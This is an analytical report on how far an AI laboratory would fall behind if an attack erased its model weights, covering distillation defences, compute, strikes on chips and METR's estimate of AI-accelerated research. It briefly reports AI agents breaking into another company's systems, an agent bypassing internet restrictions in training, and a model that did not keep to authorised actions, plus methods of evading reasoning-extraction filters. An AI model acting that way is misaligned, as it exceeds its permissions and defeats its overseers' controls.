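Followers may lose access to American models without any attack. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI hid their models' full reasoning and used automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's older safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning in the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

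Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It has also started charging for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue, which suggests the company takes the problem seriously.

A cut of 90 to 99% may still leave followers with plenty of data. If it applied evenly to the 180 million messages collected over five months, 1.8 to 18 million would remain. The upper figure exceeds the total in Anthropic's February accusations. Ho notes that the small models trained on R1's outputs needed only about 4 billion tokens, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But matching a frontier model would take far more data than training those small models did, and the defences may have blocked the most useful answers.

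Developers can also get around some of the defences. ChinaTalk describes Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models learned a great deal from the reconstructions. When a model works as a coding assistant, its customer has to see the edits it makes and the tests it runs. Without seeing the hidden reasoning, a Chinese developer can record those actions and keep the ones that produce working code as training data.

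Another defence alters the reasoning a model reveals so that students learn less from it, while the teacher works as well as before. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) find shortcomings in the existing methods for doing this. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive or produce worse students.

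The most reliable way to stop followers learning from a model is to keep it private. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American laboratories held their models back for an extra six months before release. Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between released models might hardly change, while the true gap might grow. Likewise, if an attack destroys an unreleased model, followers haven't learned anything from it yet, so its loss can't slow them until the date they would have gained access to it.

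Successful defences would mainly lengthen a developer's lead before an attack. While the followers were losing their borrowed months, q would be below 1. They would then return to the normal pace, perhaps ten or more months behind, and the loss of an American model would make little difference to their speed. Ahmed forecasts a gap of up to nine months, partly because of the crackdown on distillation. A nine-month gap would mean that Chinese developers had lost only about two of their borrowed months. If the defences hold, the Chinese models released in 2027 should give much better evidence about q than any of the estimates above.

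### Borrowed models as a stopgap

A developer that has lost its weights can also use other companies' models. It can run one to serve customers and help its researchers, which limits the temporary fall in its lead. It can also use one as a teacher for the replacement model, which might speed up the rebuild.

In the earlier example, a developer that lost all its recent models fell back seven months by switching to the best open-weight model. Its closest rival was only two months behind the lost model. If the developer could rent the rival's model, its researchers would fall back two months instead of seven, and two months later they would be using a model as good as the one they had lost. This wouldn't restore the developer's lead, because the rival owns the model, but it would help the researchers stay productive. In a six-month rebuild, every rise of 0.1 in k saves 0.6 months of lead.

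#### Renting a rival's model

The rival's terms may forbid the most valuable uses of its models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". That clearly covers training a replacement model on those outputs. On a broad reading, it could also cover using the rival's model to write the training code, which is help a developer would want after losing its weights. The rival might waive the rule, but it would then give up part of the advantage it had just gained.

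Access can also end without warning. The Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported that on 12 June 2026 the American government banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone. A developer that depended on the model would have needed a replacement immediately. Developers might also hesitate to send unpublished research code to a competitor's servers.

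#### Using an open-weight model

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that the developer runs on its own chips. Hardware requirements keep most people from running the largest models, but they shouldn't be a problem for a leading laboratory. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data, but a laboratory that still has its own data and methods can manage without one.

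Licences vary, and some open models allow nearly any use. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western laboratory had a legal way to learn from a Chinese Kimi model but was forbidden to use GPT or Claude in the same way. An American developer that lost its weights could therefore find it legally easier to learn from a Chinese competitor than from an American one.

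Building a replacement on Kimi K3 could be politically awkward for an American company, which might have to explain the choice to its government customers. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with banned American chips and with data illicitly obtained from American laboratories.

The quality of open models also limits how well they could replace the lost model, since they lag further on private tests than on public ones. Researchers who switched to an open model might find it almost as good for routine coding but much worse for the long, unfamiliar tasks where they had relied on the lost model most.

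Learning from a weaker model also can't fully restore the developer's lead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. A former leader that distilled from an open-weight model would have the same problem and need its own reinforcement learning to make up the remaining months.

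A developer that lost its weights may still have many of the lost model's answers, including the full reasoning that competitors never saw, because laboratories routinely distil their large models into smaller ones. If those records survived the attack, the developer could retrain a base model and then train it on them. That would recover some of the lost model's skills without repeating all of the original trial and error. The records are much less dangerous to keep than a spare copy of the weights, because a thief would still have to train a model on them. A developer that worries about losing its weights therefore has good reason to store a large, well-chosen set of its best model's outputs offline.

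## How computing power helps a developer recover lost months

A developer that has lost its weights but kept its chips is better placed to catch up than a company that has always been months behind. Both have to train a new model to reach the frontier, but the company that was always behind usually has too few chips, and will still have too few when the new model is finished. The developer that lost its weights can retrain on some of its chips, keep running experiments on the rest, and use the results to make the replacement better than the original.

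Chips used for the rerun aren't available for work on the next model. This lowers the developer's retained progress, k, by an amount that depends on how much of its research compute normally goes into training finished models.

### What it costs to repeat the training

The final training runs that produce released models take up a small part of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

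If a year's final runs take 9.6% of a year's research compute, repeating them all would use about 1.2 months' worth of that compute. If the developer's other research slows in proportion to the chips it gives up, the developer also loses about 1.2 months of its lead over a follower working at normal pace, however long the rebuild takes. This loss equals (1 − k)R, where R is the length of the rebuild and k is the pace of the other research during it, as a fraction of normal. A six-month rebuild would leave 81% of research compute for other work, while a three-month rebuild would leave 62% for half as long.

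The last column of the table applies the same calculation to all three companies.

| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs | Lead lost by repeating a year's final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | 1.2 months |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | 12.3% | 1.5 months |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | 22.6% | 2.7 months |

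These figures may be too high. A year's final runs cover every model a company released, and a developer might only need to rebuild the best one. Without its video models, for example, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Research also has diminishing returns to compute, so losing a fifth of the chips should reduce progress by less than a fifth. On the other hand, the OpenAI figure is from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. If that has raised the share of research compute that goes into finished models, a rerun would now take up more of a developer's compute.

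The computing needed for the rerun alone would therefore account for perhaps one to three months of lost lead. Earlier examples assumed that a developer made either half its normal progress or none during a six-month rebuild, and so lost three or six months. The rest of that loss would have to come from other damage, such as staff leaving, missing records, or engineers spending time on the rerun. Post-training researchers need a strong base model to test their methods on, so until the new one was ready, they would have to make do with an older model or another developer's.

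A leading laboratory can afford the rerun, and is more likely to run short of time than of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If that split and the 9.6% share still hold, a year's final runs cost about $2.4 billion, which is less than three weeks' use of all OpenAI's chips. The rerun would take longer than three weeks, however, because each step of a training run depends on the one before. Beyond some point, extra chips hardly shorten the run.

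#### The chips that served customers

Losing the model also frees some chips. About half of OpenAI's chips, for example, would no longer have its best model to run. Moving about a fifth of those to research would make up for everything a six-month rebuild took from research. The rest could serve customers with an older model or an open-weight one.

But a developer with a worse product has less income, and it may not own its chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as mostly renting from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies could easily find other customers. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours. A developer that lost its weights would keep its chips only if it could keep paying for them, which might mean persuading investors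 to cover several months of lost sales. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are safer because their parent companies own very large numbers of chips and have other sources of income.

#### Improving on the lost model

Developers settle much of a model's design months before they release it, which is why Denain and Wu compare research spending with the models released one quarter later. Research continues during those months, so on the day of the attack the developer will already know of improvements that came too late for the lost model, and it can put them into the replacement immediately.

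The loss depends on what the developer had been planning. If it was about to train a new base model anyway, it can do so on schedule, and the lasting loss may be small. The worst time to lose the weights is just after it has finished a new base model, when it was expecting to spend a year improving that model with further post-training, which takes relatively little computing power. It would then have to repeat the much larger computation of training the base model before it could start the post-training.

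### How much more compute American developers have

Epoch AI measures a fleet of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the fleet's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The table gives Epoch's estimates for five American laboratories at the end of 2025. The figure for China comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and covers the whole country.

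| Developer or country | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |
| All of China | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

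ChinaTalk reached its figure of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by adding up chips from every source. Chinese companies had bought about 460,000 legally from abroad and smuggled in another 452,000, while Chinese manufacturers had supplied about 904,000. The largest and least certain part, just over a million, was capacity that Chinese companies rent in foreign datacentres. ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs for its work, and again got about 2.8 million. The two estimates had different authors, who compared notes only after finishing, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the second author admits that his method involved a lot of guessing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

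On these central estimates, OpenAI alone had about 60% as much compute as all of China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that the two were about equal. The ranges are wide enough that both could be right.

The gap in computing power between individual American and Chinese developers is much larger than the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies divide a smaller total among many projects. In the table above, OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's, although the Chinese figures cover a slightly later period, when budgets were generally higher. Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware it owns, so the true ratio for Z.ai may be a little lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Lin Junyang, technical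 lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said the difference between American and Chinese laboratories was one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The 16-fold ratio that the Institute for Progress used is near the lower end of that range.

#### Whether efficiency can make up for it

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete by using it more efficiently. One argument that it could is that a company short of chips has to find ways to save them, and can gamble on risky ideas because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek's R1 seems to have needed only about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

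Ho thinks developers with more compute have the greater advantages. Finding more efficient methods takes experiments, which require compute. Some methods, including the transformer, save proportionally more in larger training runs, so they help the biggest developers most. Because he also doubts that copying methods or distillation would close the gap, he concludes that efficiency probably can't offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. He acknowledges that his evidence is limited and that a breakthrough is possible, but he expects the gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years.

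However, Ho notes that the most capable models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute, and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Anthropic ended 2025 with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute but had the highest ECI score in early August 2026.

#### The lead that compute supports

A compute advantage translates roughly into a lead in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with one to two years. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, which makes ten times the compute worth just under 11 months. Followers then reduce the lead through distillation and other borrowing.

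If that is broadly right, a well-equipped developer whose model was erased would lose less of its lead over the long run than the formula implies. A Chinese developer might catch up while an American leader rebuilt, but it would still have perhaps a tenth of the leader's chips. Once the leader had a frontier model again, it should progress faster than the follower until roughly the old gap returned. The formula does not include this recovery, because in it both sides return to the same speed. How long the recovery would take is unknown, but it could be years.

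The developer can't expect computing power to help as much against domestic rivals. The compute ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap substantially. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic, a large lead but far short of tenfold. A laboratory that lost first place to one of the others would have to regain it without an overwhelming advantage in chips, and Anthropic would probably have fewer chips than the rival that overtook it.

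The attacker's country might also lose some of its compute. Rented foreign capacity makes up about 36% of ChinaTalk's total for China. If an American government blamed China for erasing a laboratory's weights and managed to end that access, China would be left with about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. At 3.25 months per doubling, that loss would eventually put its developers about two months further behind. The setback might be smaller, because ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training. But some evidently try. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, carrying training data to about 300 servers they had rented there.

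### What happens when an attack destroys the chips

A government that wanted to slow a rival for longer might attack the chips themselves. A 2026 simulation of military strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure estimates the resulting delay.

The simulation sets targets for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new method halves the compute needed for some result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. One target represents AI that does research better than people, and a later one represents superintelligence. The simulation estimates how much compute each country will have from a forecast of global chip production and Epoch AI's data on datacentres. China's share starts at about 14%, based partly on ChinaTalk's estimates, and falls to 9% by the date of the strike because the simulation assumes that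 smuggling and foreign rental become harder. More compute also leads to better methods, since researchers with more chips can run more experiments. The delay is how much later a country reaches a target with the strike than without it.

| Strike | What it destroys | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentres | 50 to 90% of a country's existing AI compute | Very little delay |
| Chip supply | The few factories that make and package advanced chips | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only for an early strike |
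| Both together | Existing compute and the factories | A similar peak, but later strikes still work |
| Both, with repeated attacks | The same, plus 90% of new compute every month | The longest delays |

In every scenario, a strike in the last year before a country would have built superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. Across all strike dates, the delay ranged from roughly one to five years.

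Destroying datacentres achieves little because most of the compute that a growing developer will use doesn't exist yet. If a developer's fleet quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 100 chips today become 400 in a year. If a strike destroys 90 of the original 100 and the planned deliveries still arrive, the developer will have 310. Stopping the deliveries would be more effective, but it works best years before superintelligence, when there is the least evidence that a strike is needed. A developer close to superintelligence already has most of the chips it needs.

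The simulation assumes that a country under attack would pay whatever was needed to keep building datacentres on schedule. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund recently bombed datacentres, and the delays would then be longer unless the government paid.

#### Pooling a country's compute

A government could also respond by giving the leading laboratory other companies' chips. In the simulation, the laboratory receives 90% of the country's surviving compute and of every later delivery, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined strike on datacentres and factories. After a strike on the factories alone, the laboratory could finish sooner than if nobody had attacked.

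The United States has plenty of compute to pool. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of global compute, or roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. Nine tenths of those five companies' compute would be more than seven times what OpenAI had. At 3.25 months per doubling, such an increase should eventually be worth about nine months, more than a developer would lose in most of the rebuilds considered here. Pooling that much would also take computing power away from a large part of the American economy, so a government would probably do it only in an emergency.

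If an attack erased one laboratory's weights, however, the government might prefer to give the chips to the second laboratory, which would still have a frontier model and could use them immediately. It could even move the first laboratory's staff and chips there. That might preserve the country's lead better than rebuilding the lost model, while ending the first laboratory's chances of recovering its place.

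#### What carries over to erased weights

The simulation deals with destroyed chips, so its delays in years don't apply to a developer that has lost only its weights and doesn't have to wait for new hardware. But two of the reasons the effects of strikes fade still apply. An attack can't undo discoveries that researchers have already made, and chip fleets grow so quickly that repeating a training run takes a shrinking share of them. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a run that needed a fifth of the fleet at the time of the attack would need a tenth of the larger fleet six months later.

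Destroying the chip factories in Taiwan would slow Chinese developers along with American ones, because China relies heavily on Nvidia chips made there. Erasing an American laboratory's weights would leave Chinese developers' hardware intact. The resulting delay would be much shorter, but each month of it might narrow the gap about as much as a month of delay from destroying the factories, or more.

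### Developers that lost time without an attack

Several leading developers have fallen behind or stopped work for reasons unrelated to sabotage. They all kept their weights, so they could still sell their models and use them for research. These cases are therefore better evidence of how a large developer catches up than of how it would cope without a model.

#### Google after GPT-4

Until late 2022 Google was arguably the leading developer of language models. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4 in March 2023. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023 and released it in February 2024, about 11 months after GPT-4.

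In March 2025, two years after GPT-4 came out, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI from OpenAI's o1. OpenAI regained the lead within a month, and did so again within a month after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November.

Google's recovery shows that a developer with ample chips and experienced researchers can return to the frontier from almost a year behind. But Google may have had an easier target than a developer that lost its weights would, because GPT-4 held the top published score for about a year, including much of the time Google was catching up. Google also merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, while it was still behind, and caution about releasing products may have caused some of its delay. It is therefore hard to say how much of the recovery was due to compute.

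Compute did not keep Google in front either. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in August 2026 its best released model, then about six months old, was about seven months behind Anthropic's.

#### Meta between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. It had announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but Epoch AI mentions reports that the company discussed abandoning it. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

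Before the gap, Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models, though it already trailed the best closed models. In August 2026 it ranked between fifth and seventh on the ECI, roughly level with Google and xAI and about seven months behind the leaders. A shortage of chips doesn't explain this, because Meta's laboratory had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the range for that estimate overlaps with Anthropic's.

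Meta's method had produced a disappointing model. While trying to catch up, it hired new leaders and researchers and moved away from open releases. The new unit took about nine months to release its first model. A developer that lost its weights would probably need less time to rebuild, because it would start with a team that already worked together and a method that had produced a frontier model. Meta's experience is more relevant to a developer whose best people left after the attack, since that developer would have the chips but would need a new team to use them.

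#### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning intended for deployed models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

This did not visibly harm OpenAI's rank. OpenAI was second on the ECI at the start of August, less than a point behind Anthropic, and took first place in September with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167. But OpenAI already had that model in early August, so a pause in training would mostly have delayed later models.

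A longer interruption followed in late September. After an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

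By November OpenAI was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model replaced the shelved one, the delay was probably a month or two, though this is only a guess from the dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had moved about half a year of normal progress ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI appears to have lost first place. The delay would account for at most a third of that gap, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have been closer to Anthropic's model than GPT-6 Astra was.

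OpenAI's rivals also slowed down. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. When a leader and its follower pause for the same length of time, k and q fall together and the lead doesn't change, so OpenAI's loss of rank is a poor guide to how much of its lead a developer loses when it pauses and its rivals keep working.

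Rivals would have less reason to stop if an attacker erased one developer's weights, but they might still take some systems offline for a while to check whether the same attacker had reached theirs. If the closest rival lost one month of progress this way during a six-month rebuild, its pace, q, would be 5/6 of normal, and the attacked developer would lose one month less of its lead.

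## When a few months decide the outcome

If AI progress continues at a steady pace, a developer that loses three months of its lead is slightly less far ahead and can try to regain them. But if AI systems start doing most of the research, three months might separate a country that has superintelligence from one that doesn't. People who debate sabotage between states disagree about how likely the second case is.

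### The dispute over small gaps

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would let one state dominate the others. Besides the small gap between the United States and China, they give two main reasons. China could very likely steal an American model, and so stay competitive even if its own developers fell behind. A state that was behind in AI could also probably protect its nuclear weapons well enough to threaten retaliation.

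Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen suddenly once AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, rather than assisting people as they do today. They call this an intelligence recursion. The first country to reach one could scale up its research so much that rivals only months behind would never catch up.

Part of Hendrycks and Khoja's evidence is what AI companies expect. They quote Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman, who imagined a decade's research being done in a year or a month. Executives' expectations don't show that a recursion would work, and both men have companies to promote. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

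A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, evidently a co-author of the original MAIM proposal, accepts that states would have less reason to attack each other if they were confident that the gap in capabilities would stay small. But the commenter adds that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if progress sped up.

Faster progress would also weaken the argument from theft. If research had become four times as fast, a stolen model a month out of date would be missing as much progress as used to take four months. The thief would also need enough chips to use the model for research on the same scale as its owner.

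The argument from nuclear weapons is stronger. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. But the state would have to keep its lead long enough to build, test and deploy the necessary weapons, and factories can't speed up as easily as software research.

### How a small lead in time becomes a large one in capability

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its newest model makes its research four times as fast. The follower still works at the old pace and needs three months to build an equally helpful model. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 12, while the follower makes three months' worth. The leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace, is now

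3 + 12 − 3 = 12.

The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the normal pace is about 14 points a year, the lead has grown from 3.5 to 14 points. That is slightly more than the difference between the best models of August 2025 and August 2026.

The follower still reaches every level exactly three months after the leader, as it would have at the old pace. The follower could therefore stay only months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney predict, even if the difference in capability becomes very large, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict.

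How much a lead of a few months matters depends on whether the pace of AI research keeps rising. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. In that case, a three-month lead would be enormous. If research instead ran into diminishing returns, three months would represent less and less progress.

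An attack just as the leader gets its new model could put the follower ahead. Suppose the rebuild takes six months and the leader makes no other progress. After three months the follower reaches the leader's pre-attack level and speeds up fourfold, so by the end of the rebuild it is 12 months ahead at the old pace, instead of the 12 months behind it would have been without the attack. The basic formula correctly gives a loss of six calendar months of lead, but at the new pace a developer makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in two years.

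### What the lost model was doing for research

If the lost model was doing much of the developer's research, its loss also lowers retained progress, k. Suppose the model had multiplied the developer's overall pace by m. Without it, the developer's researchers work at their unaided pace. A rival that keeps an equally helpful model moves m times as fast, so k is at most 1/m. Retraining, departures and missing records can lower k further.

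The table shows what this limit implies for a six-month rebuild when the rival keeps its normal pace. The losses are minimums.

| Multiplier (m) | Highest possible k | Lead lost, in months at the current pace | Lead lost, in months at the unaided pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 54 |

The loss in calendar time can't exceed the six months the rebuild takes, so it grows slowly as m rises, but the loss in capability has no such limit. With fully automated research, m would be very large and k close to zero.

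If the developer can use a substitute model that multiplies its pace of research by s, the limit on k rises to s/m. With m at 4, an open-weight model that doubled the pace would raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.5 and reduce the minimum loss from 4.5 months to 3.

A rival's model might not be a very good substitute, even if the rival allowed its use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The newer model was unreleased, so a competitor that had lost its own weights could rent only the models Anthropic sold to the public.

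#### Why a tenfold gain in productivity isn't a tenfold gain in progress

Those self-reports came from informal polls and interviews, and they would be the wrong figure for m even if accurate. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment of Anthropic, which her article discusses.

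Cotra notes that capabilities depend on both better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace of progress requires methods to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range to two to three times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better methods in turn depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to sustain it. Cotra's rough guess is that they would now need to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace.

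Using 10 in the limit would make k at most 0.1, so the developer would lose at least 5.4 months of its lead in a six-month rebuild. Using the overall multiplier of 2 makes k at most 0.5 and reduces the minimum loss to three months.

By the same reasoning, a mediocre substitute is more useful than it looks. Suppose the developer falls back on an AI model that gives its researchers half as much help. In Cotra's simple model, methods then improve about 30% more slowly, but the overall pace falls by slightly less than a quarter because compute keeps growing. The limit on k would be about 0.77, and the minimum loss would be about 1.4 months.

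But if the developer has no substitute, the loss may be a little larger than the limit implies. Its researchers would work unaided on harder problems than they faced before AI started helping, so they would probably progress more slowly than they did then.

#### Followers with less help from AI

The calculation so far assumes that the rival gets as much help from its own model as the leader did. A foreign follower with a weaker model and fewer chips may get much less. Suppose AI doubles the leader's pace but makes the follower only 1.3 times as fast. The follower's pace, q, is then 0.65 of the leader's normal pace. If the leader loses its model and k falls to 0.5, its lead shrinks by only 0.9 months during a six-month rebuild.

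The attack still set the leader back three months. Without it, the lead would have grown by 2.1 months over the same period, because the leader was already advancing faster. An attacker in this position could do a lot of damage without appearing to catch up much.

### How much AI is speeding up research

The best public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

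METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

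Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. thezvi notes that in late September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

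The difference between 1.5 and two is well within the uncertainty, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy's threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and she thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

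#### From METR's estimate to a limit on k

Not all of the acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. If progress was twice as fast as before, it would then have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, which gives

m = 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67.

So k could be at most 0.6, and Anthropic would lose at least 2.4 months of its lead over a rival with equally helpful AI during a six-month rebuild. At METR's outer figures of 1.3 and three times the old pace, keeping the 80%, the minimum loss would be 1.1 and 3.2 months respectively. METR didn't publish these multipliers, and the 80% is a guess.

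#### Doubts about the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning and have to rely on its judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, gave two good reasons for the secrecy in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could help others go faster.

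The published index figure also depends on how METR calculated it. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Other developers may have accelerated less than Anthropic, which would mean Anthropic has been pulling ahead. It could also be that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

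The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has doubled once, so Anthropic's speedup may be the delayed benefit of the same training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

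METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It argues that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but its reasons are redacted. OpenAI's scores count against that argument, because they kept rising at the faster rate when AI agents were too weak to do much research. If Anthropic's acceleration has the same cause, m could be close to 1, and losing the model would slow its research much less.

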